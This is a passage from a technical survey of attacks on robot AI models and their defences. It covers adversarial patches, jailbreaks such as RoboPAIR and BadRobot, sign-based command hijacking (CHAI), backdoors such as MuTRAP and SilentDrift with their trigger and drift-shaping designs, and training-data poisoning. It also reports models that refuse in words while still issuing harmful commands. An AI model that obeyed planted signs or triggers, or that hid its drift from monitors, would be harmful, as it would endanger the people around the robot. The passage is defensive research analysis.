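| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1/10 | 41–96% | 0/10 |

The figures are task success rates, and the ranges cover the four groups of LIBERO tasks. Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned. That holds for OpenVLA, though it succeeded in only 5 of 10 real trials even without an attack. The claim is hard to accept for π₀-fast, because a simulated projection barely affected it, while a real one cut its successes from ten in ten trials to none. Ten trials are few, but that drop is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between the simulated and real results may partly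 reflect weaker training, since the real task was different and the models had only an hour of demonstrations to learn it from. Either way, a good score under simulated interference is weak evidence that a robot will withstand real interference.

The study also jammed the microphone with inaudible ultrasound, which left the VLA without an instruction. On tasks where the same scene could call for several different jobs, π₀ fell from 95.8% to 4.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still completed 97.6% of one group in which each scene had only one associated job, presumably because the picture alone told it what to do. (Attackers can also inject speech, but that raises the question of whose words the robot should obey.)

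Most of these attacks destroy information instead of steering the robot towards a chosen result. On the real arm, they still made the gripper open and drop what it held, and made the arm hit objects or pick up the wrong one.

### Other models, angles and lighting

Many patches work only on the model they were designed for. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, presents UPA-RFAS, a method that aims to make one patch work on unknown architectures, fine-tuned versions and real scenes. When Wang and colleagues applied the method themselves, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% on every group of tasks, but π₀ still succeeded in 53% of episodes on the group used to design its patch and in 97% on another. Under VLA-Hijack, π₀ succeeded in only 8% to 40% of episodes. Wang's team may not have got the best out of UPA-RFAS, so these results don't settle how strong it can be. They do suggest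 that an attack that succeeds against OpenVLA, the usual target and apparently one of the more fragile, may not work against VLAs in general.

A patch also has to keep working despite changes in angle, distance and light, partial obstruction, and the camera's automatic exposure. Attackers therefore optimize its average effect over many simulated views. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues used this approach to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from most angles. Wang and colleagues describe Tex3D, an attack on robots that builds on this approach by spreading the pattern over an object's surface so that it still works when the camera moves around the object.

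*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same alteration can be harmless in one arrangement of pose, lighting and objects and hazardous in another. An average success rate doesn't show this variation. An attacker who can choose when and where to place a patch will pick an arrangement in which it works, so a patch that fails in most kitchens may still be a serious problem in one of them.

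### An opponent who stays within the rules

An attacker can also influence a controller's observations by behaving strangely in the same environment, without altering pixels or sensors. Researchers call a policy trained to do this an adversarial policy. It makes only legal moves and learns which ones lead the controller into situations it handles badly.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) showed in simulated humanoids that accurate observations of an opponent can mislead a learned controller. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker by reinforcement learning, using less than 3% of the time steps that the original players had needed. Instead of learning to block, the new blocker collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner usually lost its balance and fell without being touched.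 When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every game, which showed that seeing the blocker had caused its failures.

The victims in that study were fairly weak players, but stronger ones can be misled too. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program better than any human. The adversary, which could query KataGo's network without limit, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until too late. One strong amateur learned the trick and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

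Training against a known adversary gives limited protection. Gleave's team retrained their runner against the collapsing blocker and it learned to win, but the same attack method then produced a new blocker that beat it. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences for Go: adding hand-built examples of the ring to KataGo's training, running repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were further variations on the ring.

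Go's conditions are unusually favourable to a defender because the rules are fixed, both players have perfect information, and practice games are easy to run. A delivery robot among pedestrians has none of these advantages. But the attacks in Go needed a great many games against the victim, and an attacker without a copy of the robot's policy or a good simulator would struggle to run a comparable number of trials.

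### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts altered observations into the training data, together with the action the robot should have taken. In its strict form it solves one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(π_θ(o + δ), a*) ]

where θ stands for the policy's weights and a* for the correct action. The inner search looks for the worst change within the limit, and the outer one adjusts the weights to withstand it. The inner search is never exhaustive for a large model, so the policy becomes harder to fool with the changes it has met, but with no guarantee about the rest.

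*Phantom Menace* used a looser version. It replaced the inner search with a random choice from its six camera attacks, which it applied to 30% of the training data. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success rate on one group of simulated tasks rose from 0% to 66.6%. Against spliced frames, it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4% on the same tasks. On clean images, OpenVLA's success rate fell by about 3 percentage points, but π₀'s fell by nearly 8 points on the longest tasks. The paper tested the retrained models only in simulation and on the same six kinds of attack, although it describes the gains as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances.

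A policy can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) aimed a simulated spotlight at the scenes given to SmolVLA, a small VLA, and ran 500 episodes on each of three groups of LIBERO tasks. The light easily disrupted the model. Retraining it with varied lighting added to the images made it appear highly robust, but real-world experiments showed that it had merely learned to ignore colour. A home robot with this fault might work well under any lamp but fail when asked to fetch the red cup rather than the blue one.

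### Checking the image against the joints

Adversarial training tries to make the policy itself resistant. Wang and colleagues leave the weights alone and use a second source of information, the robot's joint sensors, which a patch cannot affect. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, software calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the VLA's internal features to find where the model locates the arm, and measures the disagreement:

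D = √( Σₖ wₖ dₖ² )

The sum runs over small pieces k of the image. The weight wₖ is the share of robot-like features found in piece k, and dₖ is the distance from that piece to the nearest piece that should contain the robot. If D is too high, the software hides the most suspicious pieces from the model until D falls again or the software reaches a set limit.

On the real arm, the check detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials and raised the number of successes from 5 to 16. The team also tested attackers who knew about the check and included D in their own objective. These attackers could cause errors or avoid detection but could not do both well, though this was tested with only one attack method, on OpenVLA and one group of tasks. The check also kept working when the lighting and background changed.

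The researchers acknowledge that the check would miss a patch that makes a glass look like empty counter without disturbing the image of the arm. The check also relies on genuine joint readings, so an attacker who can publish forged ones on the robot's internal network could hide a patch or trigger constant false alarms.

### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result by more than a stated amount. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers such a defence against any patch that fits inside a square of P × P pixels, regardless of its pattern or position.

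The patch's location is unknown, so the software uses K masks, blank areas arranged so that at least one completely covers any patch of the permitted size. It applies one mask i and runs the VLA to get an action chunk Aᵢ. It then adds each mask j in turn and runs the VLA again to get a chunk Aᵢⱼ. It accepts Aᵢ only if every Aᵢⱼ is close to it. At least one of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so an accepted chunk is always close to one that the VLA would have produced with no patch in view, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

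"Close" needs a definition, since hiding part of an image changes a robot's action slightly even without an attack. CertVLA measures this normal variation for each pair of masks on clean runs and divides every disagreement by it, to give a score z. The score for a whole episode is

S = max over decisions q [ min over first masks i ( max over second masks j of z ) ]

At each decision, at least one first mask must give a result close to those of all the second masks, and the episode is judged by its worst decision. The developers then use further clean runs to set a threshold so that an ordinary episode fails with probability at most α, provided it resembles those runs. A developer who wants fewer false rejections must accept a looser definition of "close".

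If every decision in an episode passes, the certificate covers the whole trajectory, which is much stronger than certifying a single image. The certificate still does not guarantee that the robot will finish its task. The VLA might choose badly when part of the picture is hidden, even without a patch, so Lu and colleagues also need the policy to succeed under two masks. When no first mask passes, the software returns its best guess without a certificate, and something else has to decide whether the robot should move.

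The proof also takes computing time. With ten masks, one decision could require 111 runs of the model: one without a mask, ten with one mask and a hundred with two. At π₀'s 73 milliseconds per chunk, this takes about eight seconds if the runs happen one after another. The software can stop at the first mask that passes, but it still needs at least 12 runs, which take nearly a second.

The limit on patch size is also hard to keep when the camera moves. A sticker that covers a small square in the view from across the kitchen can fill most of the image from the robot's wrist camera as the arm reaches towards it, and then the certificate no longer applies. The certificate also doesn't cover a laser or ultrasound blur that affects the whole picture.

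## Can words spoken or posted near a robot redirect it?

Words can redirect a robot even when it hears or reads them correctly, unlike a printed patch, which works by making a model misread an image. In a jailbreak, the person giving the task is the attacker, who tries to get the robot to do something its developer trained it to refuse by making it misjudge what is being asked. In a physical prompt injection, the owner gives an honest task, but the robot lets a sign or label left by somebody else change it, as with the note on the fridge about the plates, because it wrongly treats the writer as someone allowed to give it instructions.

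A home robot picks up its owner's speech and a visitor's through the same microphone. Unless it can tell voices apart, a command shouted through an open window reaches its planner as if the owner had given it.

### When the user is the attacker

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems. The attacker had white-box access to Dolphins, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's standing instructions and the robot's architecture but could not access its sensors or low-level control. The attacker could only talk to the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot whose voice assistant passed spoken commands to GPT-3.5.

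RoboPAIR adapts a chatbot attack called PAIR. In PAIR, one language model writes a request, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer from 1 to 10. The first model then uses the score to write another request. Against robots, PAIR tended to produce tutorials, or code that called functions the robot did not have. RoboPAIR gives the first model a list of the robot's real functions and adds a fourth model, which checks that the resulting code would run. The search lasts at most ten rounds.

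The team chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each one five times.

| System | Direct request | Repeated with less detail | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins (white-box) | 5/35 | 35/35 | 9/35 | 35/35 |
| Jackal (grey-box) | 1/35 | 32/35 | 5/35 | 35/35 |
| Go2 (black-box) | 3/35 | 34/35 | 17/35 | 35/35 |

The results in the second column are arguably more troubling than RoboPAIR's perfect score, which attracted most of the attention. After a robot refused, the researchers asked again and left out most of the situation, and this worked almost as well as the automated search. For the Go2, "delivering a bomb" meant walking forward a metre and sitting down. Because the same movement can be harmless or harmful depending on the surroundings, Robey and colleagues conclude that training a model to refuse harmful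 text does not carry over to robots. This also limits what the trials prove, since walking and sitting are harmless unless the robot is carrying a real bomb.

The three scores also measure different things. An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan for a short video clip, and no car moved. The Go2 had to make the requested movement. The 35 trials repeat seven tasks, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

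Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, assumed an attacker who speaks to the robot like any other user and knows nothing about the model inside. They wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions and tried them on several published systems in which a language model plans for a robot, and on a real arm. They describe three weaknesses:

- A role-playing frame can lead the model to drop its restrictions (contextual jailbreak).
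- The model can refuse in words while still issuing the command (safety misalignment).
- A harmful request can pass when the attacker rewords it as innocent-looking steps (conceptual deception).

In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned an apology and, in the next field of the same reply, an instruction to move a knife to a person. Training had taught the model to decline in conversation, but apparently not in the structured output that controls the robot's arm.

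*POEX* (2024) used a white-box attack that adds a string of optimised text to a harmful instruction. A specially trained evaluator helps select strings that lead to plans a robot can run. The experiments used 136 harmful instructions on a robot arm and in simulators. The instructions came from a benchmark that Ma and colleagues describe as having 25 scenarios with hazards such as knives and fragile objects. *POEX* reports that its attacks transferred between models and that its proposed defences had an 85% success rate against them.

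### From agreement to movement

A chatbot jailbreak has succeeded once the model writes the forbidden text. Liu and colleagues identify three conditions that an attack on a robot has to meet. The model must accept the request, the planner must produce a plan that serves it, and the robot must be able to carry the plan out. The chance of physical success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(accept) × P(coherent plan | accept) × P(execution | accept, coherent plan)

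Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model accepts 90% of harmful requests, half of the accepted requests yield a coherent plan, and the robot can carry out 40% of those plans. A study that measures how often the model fails to refuse would report 90%, but the attacker would get the intended result for only 18% of requests. The home robot might accept a request to flood the kitchen and then fail because it has no skill for turning taps. Liu and colleagues list other obstacles, such as objects out of reach and collision limits that stop the arm.

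Experiments show this gap. PAIR succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal, which Robey and colleagues attribute to plans that misused the robot's functions. Zhang's team found that existing chatbot jailbreaks largely failed on robots, partly because they conflicted with the instructions that make the model act as a planner. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) also reports lower success rates on robots than on chatbots. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists logical errors and invented functions as frequent causes of failure.

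But clumsy plans are a poor defence. RoboPAIR and POEX are designed to raise the second and third factors, and on the Jackal the changes to PAIR increased the number of successes from 5 to 35. A robot with more skills would also be able to carry out more of the requests it accepts.

Counting refusals can also lead to the opposite error, missing a successful attack. An experimenter who read only the reply would count the apology with a knife command attached as a refusal. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) avoids both errors by counting an attack as successful if the robot's actions fulfil the attacker's goal, whether or not the model recognised the request as harmful.

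### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now old models. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot attacks on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robot reasoning. They used 590 images in six sets and paired each image with a harmful request and a harmless one.

Without any attack, the Gemini model refused 88% of the harmful requests and accepted 98% of the harmless ones. Four general-purpose models refused more of the harmful requests, from 94% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 98% for Claude Haiku 4.5. So harmful requests made without an attack mostly fail, as they did in 2024.

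Rewording harmful requests still works as an attack. With conceptual deception, the Gemini model accepted 94% to 99% of harmful requests on four of the six image sets, and 29% and 37% on the other two. With RoboPAIR, it accepted 69% to 81% on the same four sets, and 17% and 25% on the others. Role-playing was less effective, at 1% to 47%. A plan check called RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's rate from 81% to 31% on one set but did not change the rate for conceptual deception there.

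These figures cover only the first of the three conditions. The researchers told the model to answer "okay" or "deny" to a single still image, and their software counts each acceptance as a success without testing whether a robot could do what was asked. This matters a good deal for conceptual deception, because rewording can make a request so mild that carrying it out would no longer cause the original harm. The low scores for safety misalignment, between 1% and 30%, are hard to interpret because that attack depends on a model giving a refusal but sending a command anyway, which a test that records only the answer cannot detect. Yeke and colleagues ran the attacks only against the Gemini model, so the other four models' good results apply only to undisguised requests.

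User jailbreaks may get more attention than they deserve, since the attacker must already be able to command the robot. Liu and colleagues warn against overemphasising them when an outsider may be able to influence the robot through what it reads.

### A sign written for a machine

*CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), came mostly from researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and was presented at an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning in 2026. It studies an outside attacker who can put up a sign where a vehicle's camera will see it but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and the standing instructions given to its model, and can send the model test images and read its answers.

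Holding up an order on a piece of cardboard often fails. In one driving scene, the model ignored a sign telling it to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, then obeyed the same word in different colours. The team therefore searched for the wording and the appearance together:

maximise over w, θ: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; w, θ)) = yᵢ ]

Here w is the sign's wording and θ is its appearance, mainly the colours of the letters and background. The function g pastes the sign into image Iᵢ, and f is the model's answer when given that image and the task instructions p. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the answer matches yᵢ, the answer the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over many images, so a sign scores well only if it works from different views.

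There are far too many possible sentences to search directly, so the search has two stages. In the first, a second language model generates short phrases, the software tests each one in plain high-contrast colours, and the second model uses the results to improve its suggestions. This produces a list of ten phrases. In the second stage, the software samples combinations of phrase and colour, keeps those that fool the target model on the most images, and then samples similar combinations.

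The team tried the signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. A driving system called DriveLM had to decide from real street photographs what a car should do. A drone running the tracking system CloudTrack had to pick out a particular police car. The researchers also built a small robot car that was supposed to stop for another vehicle in a corridor, and put printed signs on or beside that vehicle. The table shows the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's answer. For the first three tasks, the search had not used these images.

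| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decision | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, an open model small enough to run on a vehicle, appeared safer than GPT-4o partly because it was worse at the driving task. It gave the attacker's answer on a third of the images with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the signs carry over to new images better with GPT-4o because it reads text better. If they are right, improving a robot's ability to read text could make this attack easier. Two models are too few to establish that, and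 the study did not test models trained specifically for driving or flying.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poor phrase in optimised colours succeeded on 6% of images, a good phrase in plain colours on 26%, and a good phrase in optimised colours on 73%. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the researchers do not know why appearance makes such a difference.

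Most of these results come from single decisions about still images. Even the attack success rates for the robot car are based on photographs taken by its camera, so they count wrong decisions, not collisions. The team also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in AirSim, a drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on a roof strewn with debris diverted it in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and lighting kept changing.

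GPT-4o's explanations for the robot car show that it read the scene correctly. It described the obstacle and wrote that driving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

### From one robot to another

A robot that has accepted an instruction from a sign may pass it on to a robot that has not seen the sign. *When Prompts Control Robots*, a study that Liu and colleagues summarise, shows that one attack can combine text placed in the surroundings with text spread between robots.

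Suppose the home robot, which shares its chores with a cleaning robot, reads a card on the floor and accepts that the hall is off limits. It sends this claim to the cleaner in an ordinary status message, which does not record that the claim came from a card. Checking the sender's identity would not help, because the sender is genuine. The Bluetooth takeover that Laflamme passed between two G1 robots, by contrast, needed flaws in the software of each machine.

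There is still little evidence about how malicious instructions spread from one robot to another. Liu and colleagues count trust between robots among the least explored parts of the field. Demonstrating that an instruction can spread does not show how far it would spread in a fleet whose robots have different tasks and models.

### Why a wording filter is not enough

A filter that scans everything a robot reads and blocks text that looks malicious might catch a sign ordering the robot to hurt someone. It would have more trouble with CHAI's signs, which use short, polite phrases of a kind found on any street. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a filter built around English phrases would have further gaps, and many passers-by might not notice anything odd.

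Better language coverage would not solve the main problem. If the home robot is asked to leave the back door unlocked for the plumber, the request is an errand when it comes from the owner but could let in a burglar when it is written on a card that a stranger pushed through the letterbox. A filter that examines only the words has to allow both requests or block both. To separate them, the robot has to check where the request came from and what that source is allowed to change. Liu and colleagues call this semantic authority, and they would have the robot track which skills a piece of text may invoke and whether it may alter a safety rule.

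The rule for the note on the fridge, that writing may inform the robot but not command it, would also resolve the back door case. It helps less against some of CHAI's signs, because they give no orders. The sign in the simulated flight described the dangerous roof as safe, and the sign in the police-car task put a false name on a civilian car. The drones could have treated both signs as information and still made the same mistakes. A source may therefore need authority to state a fact as well as to give an order, at least when the robot is about to rely on that fact for something dangerous.

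Checking who is speaking is practical in a household, where the robot should obey only a few people. Burbano and colleagues point out that a public street has no such list of people. A self-driving car has to respond to an unfamiliar road worker holding a sign, so a car that ignored all writing would be useless there. They argue that the robot must instead judge whether an instruction suits its situation and its mission. That would be difficult for the same model that predicted a collision and drove on anyway.

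A separate check may do better. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites work by Samarakoon and colleagues in which a second model call compares the robot's plan with the original command, and reports that this substantially reduces attacks from text in the scene. The comparison should work best when a sign changes the task. If the command was to land somewhere safe and a sign falsely labels a roof as safe, the plan still matches the command, so the drone needs other evidence about the roof.

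## Can harmful behaviour be planted before deployment?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor in the model before deployment. After that, the attacker only needs to produce the trigger, which might be a word in a request, a mug on the table or the robot arm's starting position.

Planting a backdoor means training the model towards two aims at once. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, write them as a sum:

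minimise over θ: mean of L(F(x), y) over clean inputs + mean of L(F(x ⊕ τ), y′) over triggered inputs

Here x is an ordinary request, y is the right answer to it, τ is the trigger, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants. F is the model, L is the loss as before, and θ are the weights the attacker can train.

A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the attacker minimises the first term, as an honest developer would. The second term concerns only inputs that contain the trigger, which ordinary tests almost never include. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 2.5 billion two-token triggers, and testing them all at one per second would take about 80 years.

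### A trigger word in the kitchen

Al Nahian's team at Binghamton University attacked a service robot whose planner is a language model on a central server. The attacker cannot change that model, but each robot also has a soft prompt, a set of 64 trained vectors that the software puts in front of every request. The soft prompt adapts the model to kitchen work much as written instructions would, except that people cannot read it. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data.

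The attacker first searches for two-token nonsense words that push the model most strongly towards a malicious plan. The attacker then takes a tenth of the training examples, adds a trigger to each request and replaces the correct plan with the malicious one. Training on the mixture changes only the soft prompt. The experiments used 5,000 examples of household tasks and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

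With a trigger present, the attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Three steps count equally towards this rate (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), so a plan for slicing bread would score two thirds. Even if every lost point came from a missing final step, at least 92% of the plans included cutting a hand. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced a harmful step.

Ordinary performance did little to reveal the attacks. On six household tasks in a simulator, each of five attacked models did slightly better on average than its clean counterpart. Results on single tasks varied widely in both directions. One model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer with a clean copy for comparison would probably attribute such differences to chance.

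The team then gave a real robot arm a toy knife, toy fruit and a model hand, and asked it to serve an apple, including the nonsense word "herical" in the request as the trigger. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the model hand. The first five of its six steps would also have suited a harmless plan. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the work was presented at the robotics conference IROS. The article gives the trigger as "CF", but the paper mentions "CF" only as an example from earlier research.

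A single soft prompt can contain many triggers. With 20 triggers, the least reliable still scored 98.1%. In another test, two triggers set off two different plans, one of which put a cat on a stove. Carelessly chosen triggers make the backdoor easier to find, because unrelated words can also set off the malicious plan. This happened in 71.6% of cases with ten hand-picked triggers, against 2.5% with optimised ones.

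At an accidental activation rate of 2.5%, a tester who added random words to 100 ordinary requests would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one malicious plan, if the trials were independent. But the team measured accidental activation only for models with 10 or 20 triggers, and a trigger can also be an ordinary phrase. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) used "robot car", which made a small vehicle turn left whatever the rest of the instruction was.

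The attacker also has to get the trigger into a request. In the home robot, a calendar invitation could do this, since the planner reads the guests' names. Al Nahian and colleagues added their triggers directly to the request, so how well a trigger works from inside a retrieved document remains untested.

### Reading the plan before the robot moves

The same group later proposed a defence that does not require knowing the trigger. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) has a second language model judge the plan and stop the robot if a step looks harmful.

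Harm can be hard to detect when it builds up over several steps. Pouring bleach into a cup may not look like an attack until the robot serves coffee in the same cup much later. PROTEA first trims the description of the room to the objects that the plan uses. The judge then checks the plan one action at a time. After each action it accepts, another call to the language model updates a record of every relevant object, so the record shows bleach in the cup when the judge reaches the coffee step.

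To test this, the team took 750 harmless household plans and made malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviour from a set of 91 sequences they had written. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models served as judges. When they read the whole plan at once, with nothing filtered out, the best three caught 86% to 96% of the malicious plans, but Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only about half. Going step by step helped the weaker judges considerably. For the best three it mostly added false alarms:

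| Judge | Stopped plans that were malicious: whole plan | Stopped plans that were malicious: PROTEA | Malicious plans stopped: whole plan | Malicious plans stopped: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

These judges wrongly flagged throwing away clean towels as an attack, and sometimes flagged the robot for merely walking towards a bin. False alarms would be a worse problem in a real home, where malicious plans are far rarer than in the test set. If a judge wrongly stopped one harmless plan in 20, and one plan in 1,000 was malicious, the owner would get about 50 false alarms for every malicious plan.

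A judge would probably notice a plan to cut somebody's hand. The judges had most trouble with plans that threw away keys, wallets or phones, so an attacker who expected a judge could choose less obvious harm like this. Altaweel and colleagues did not test such an attacker. They also inserted the harmful steps themselves rather than running PROTEA on plans from a planner that *MuTRAP* had infected.

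*From Prompt to Physical Action* describes a narrower check, in which a second model compares each command with the operator's instruction before ROS 2 passes it on. The check can easily catch an unrequested left turn, but like PROTEA, it depends on a trustworthy second model and on output which that model can read.

### Backdoors without a readable plan

A VLA does not write out a plan for a judge to inspect. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attacker who controls the whole training process, for example as a company that trains models for others. In the first stage, the attacker trains the part of the model that processes images:

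minimise over θ: mean of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α × mean of ‖f(x + τ) − f(x)‖²

The function f gives the model's internal features for an image, and f₀ gives those of the original, clean model. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images the same. The second term, weighted by α, pushes the features of images with the trigger as far away as possible. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the part of the model that produces these features and trains the rest on clean data only. The attacker never specifies a harmful movement. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives features unlike any it has learned to handle, and the arm starts normally but gradually drifts off course.

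In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a slightly unusual set of robot joint angles at the start of a task as the trigger, which a dishonest maintenance technician could set. The attacker needs access only to the recordings used to fine-tune the model, not to the model itself. The attacker runs an automated search on a substitute model to find a shift in the joint angles that is small enough to escape notice but large enough for the model to learn. In the poisoned recordings, the attacker reverses every action, from a to −a. Random wrong movements worked less well because they gave the model no consistent pattern to learn.

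Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit action chunks. A chunk often consists of small relative movements, and the robot carries them all out before the model looks at a new image. If the attacker adds an error δᵢ to each movement, the errors add up:

E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_{K−1}

An error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 steps. A constant error would start with a jolt that monitoring software could detect, so the attack scales the error with a smooth curve, S(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the course of the attack. The poisoned recordings contain the trigger and the drift only while the gripper approaches its target. The result looks like an ordinary near miss.

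| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Where tested | Task success without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | The whole training process | A coloured block, mug or stick in view | Simulation (OpenVLA figures) | 93–100% | 0–5% task success |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% of the fine-tuning data | The arm's starting position | Real arm, five models | 79–97% | 90–98% attack success |
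| Xu and colleagues | Under 2% of the training data | A brief visual trigger near the target | Simulation | 95.3% | 93.2% attack success |

Attacks that work in simulation may work less well in a real room. When Guo's team tested *BadVLA* on a real robot arm, it succeeded in only 54% to 76% of attacks, which they attribute to changes in lighting and viewpoint. They were comparing a competitor with their own method, but the explanation is plausible because joint angles do not depend on lighting.

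Their figures also need some caution. They count any failed task as a successful attack, but robots also fail without an attack. On the longest simulated tasks, a poisoned model called ACT failed in 51.7% of ordinary episodes and 45.7% of those with the trigger, so the trigger had no visible effect there. Their main comparison also gives no failure rate for a clean model starting from the same unusual position. This matters because the LIBERO-Plus tests showed that changing the starting pose can badly disrupt VLAs that nobody has attacked.

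### What survives further training

A company that downloads a VLA usually fine-tunes it on its own tasks. This may not erase a backdoor, because training on clean data corrects only the mistakes that show up in that data, and the backdoor causes no visible mistakes if its trigger never appears.

In *BadVLA*, the researchers planted a backdoor in OpenVLA on one group of simulated tasks, then fine-tuned the model on another. Across twelve such combinations, the attack success rate stayed between 71.2% and 100%. The lower figures look like a partial recovery, but the formula behind them says otherwise:

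attack success = (1 − S₁/B₁) × (S₀/B₀), with a maximum of 1

S₁ and S₀ are the attacked model's success rates with and without the trigger, and B₁ and B₀ are those of a clean model. The model with the lowest score succeeded in 70.0% of episodes without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for the clean model. The ratio of these rates is 71.2%, which equals the model's score, so it must have failed every time the trigger appeared. By the same calculation, success with the trigger was at or near zero in all twelve cases. Fine-tuning had made some of the models worse at ordinary tasks without weakening the backdoor.

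The starting-position backdoor was less durable. Guo and colleagues propose using it as a watermark that shows whether somebody trained a model on a particular dataset. The watermark stayed easy to detect after light fine-tuning but faded as fine-tuning continued, possibly because every clean recording contains joint angles, so further training keeps adjusting how the model responds to them. Removing up to 10% of the model's neurons, a standard defence against backdoors, left the attack success rate above 90% and damaged normal performance.

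A known backdoor in a soft prompt is easier to remove than one in the large model itself. The owner can discard the soft prompt and train a new one on clean data, because the large model was never infected.

### Poisoned documents in language-model training

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anybody can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every size they tested. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Earlier research had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training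 text, which would become harder as datasets grew. Under that assumption, the largest dataset would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

The planted behaviour was limited to producing gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. That could disrupt an AI service, but the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant something far more serious, such as sending a customer's files to a stranger. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Many commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant for them.

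The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and a few bad examples may be easier to slip in. Robot data is even scarcer, and Guo's team had 100 recordings per task, so a poisoned share of 10% was ten recordings. They varied that share but not the size of the dataset, so it is unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned recordings is also enough for robots.

### Downloaded files and what a signature proves

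A developer may download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model. A soft prompt works as a very small adapter. For a model like Llama-2-7B, it contains about 260,000 numbers, while the model has 7 billion. A manufacturer that carefully vets the model but accepts a soft prompt from a contractor without checking it can still be attacked through that file, as in *MuTRAP*.

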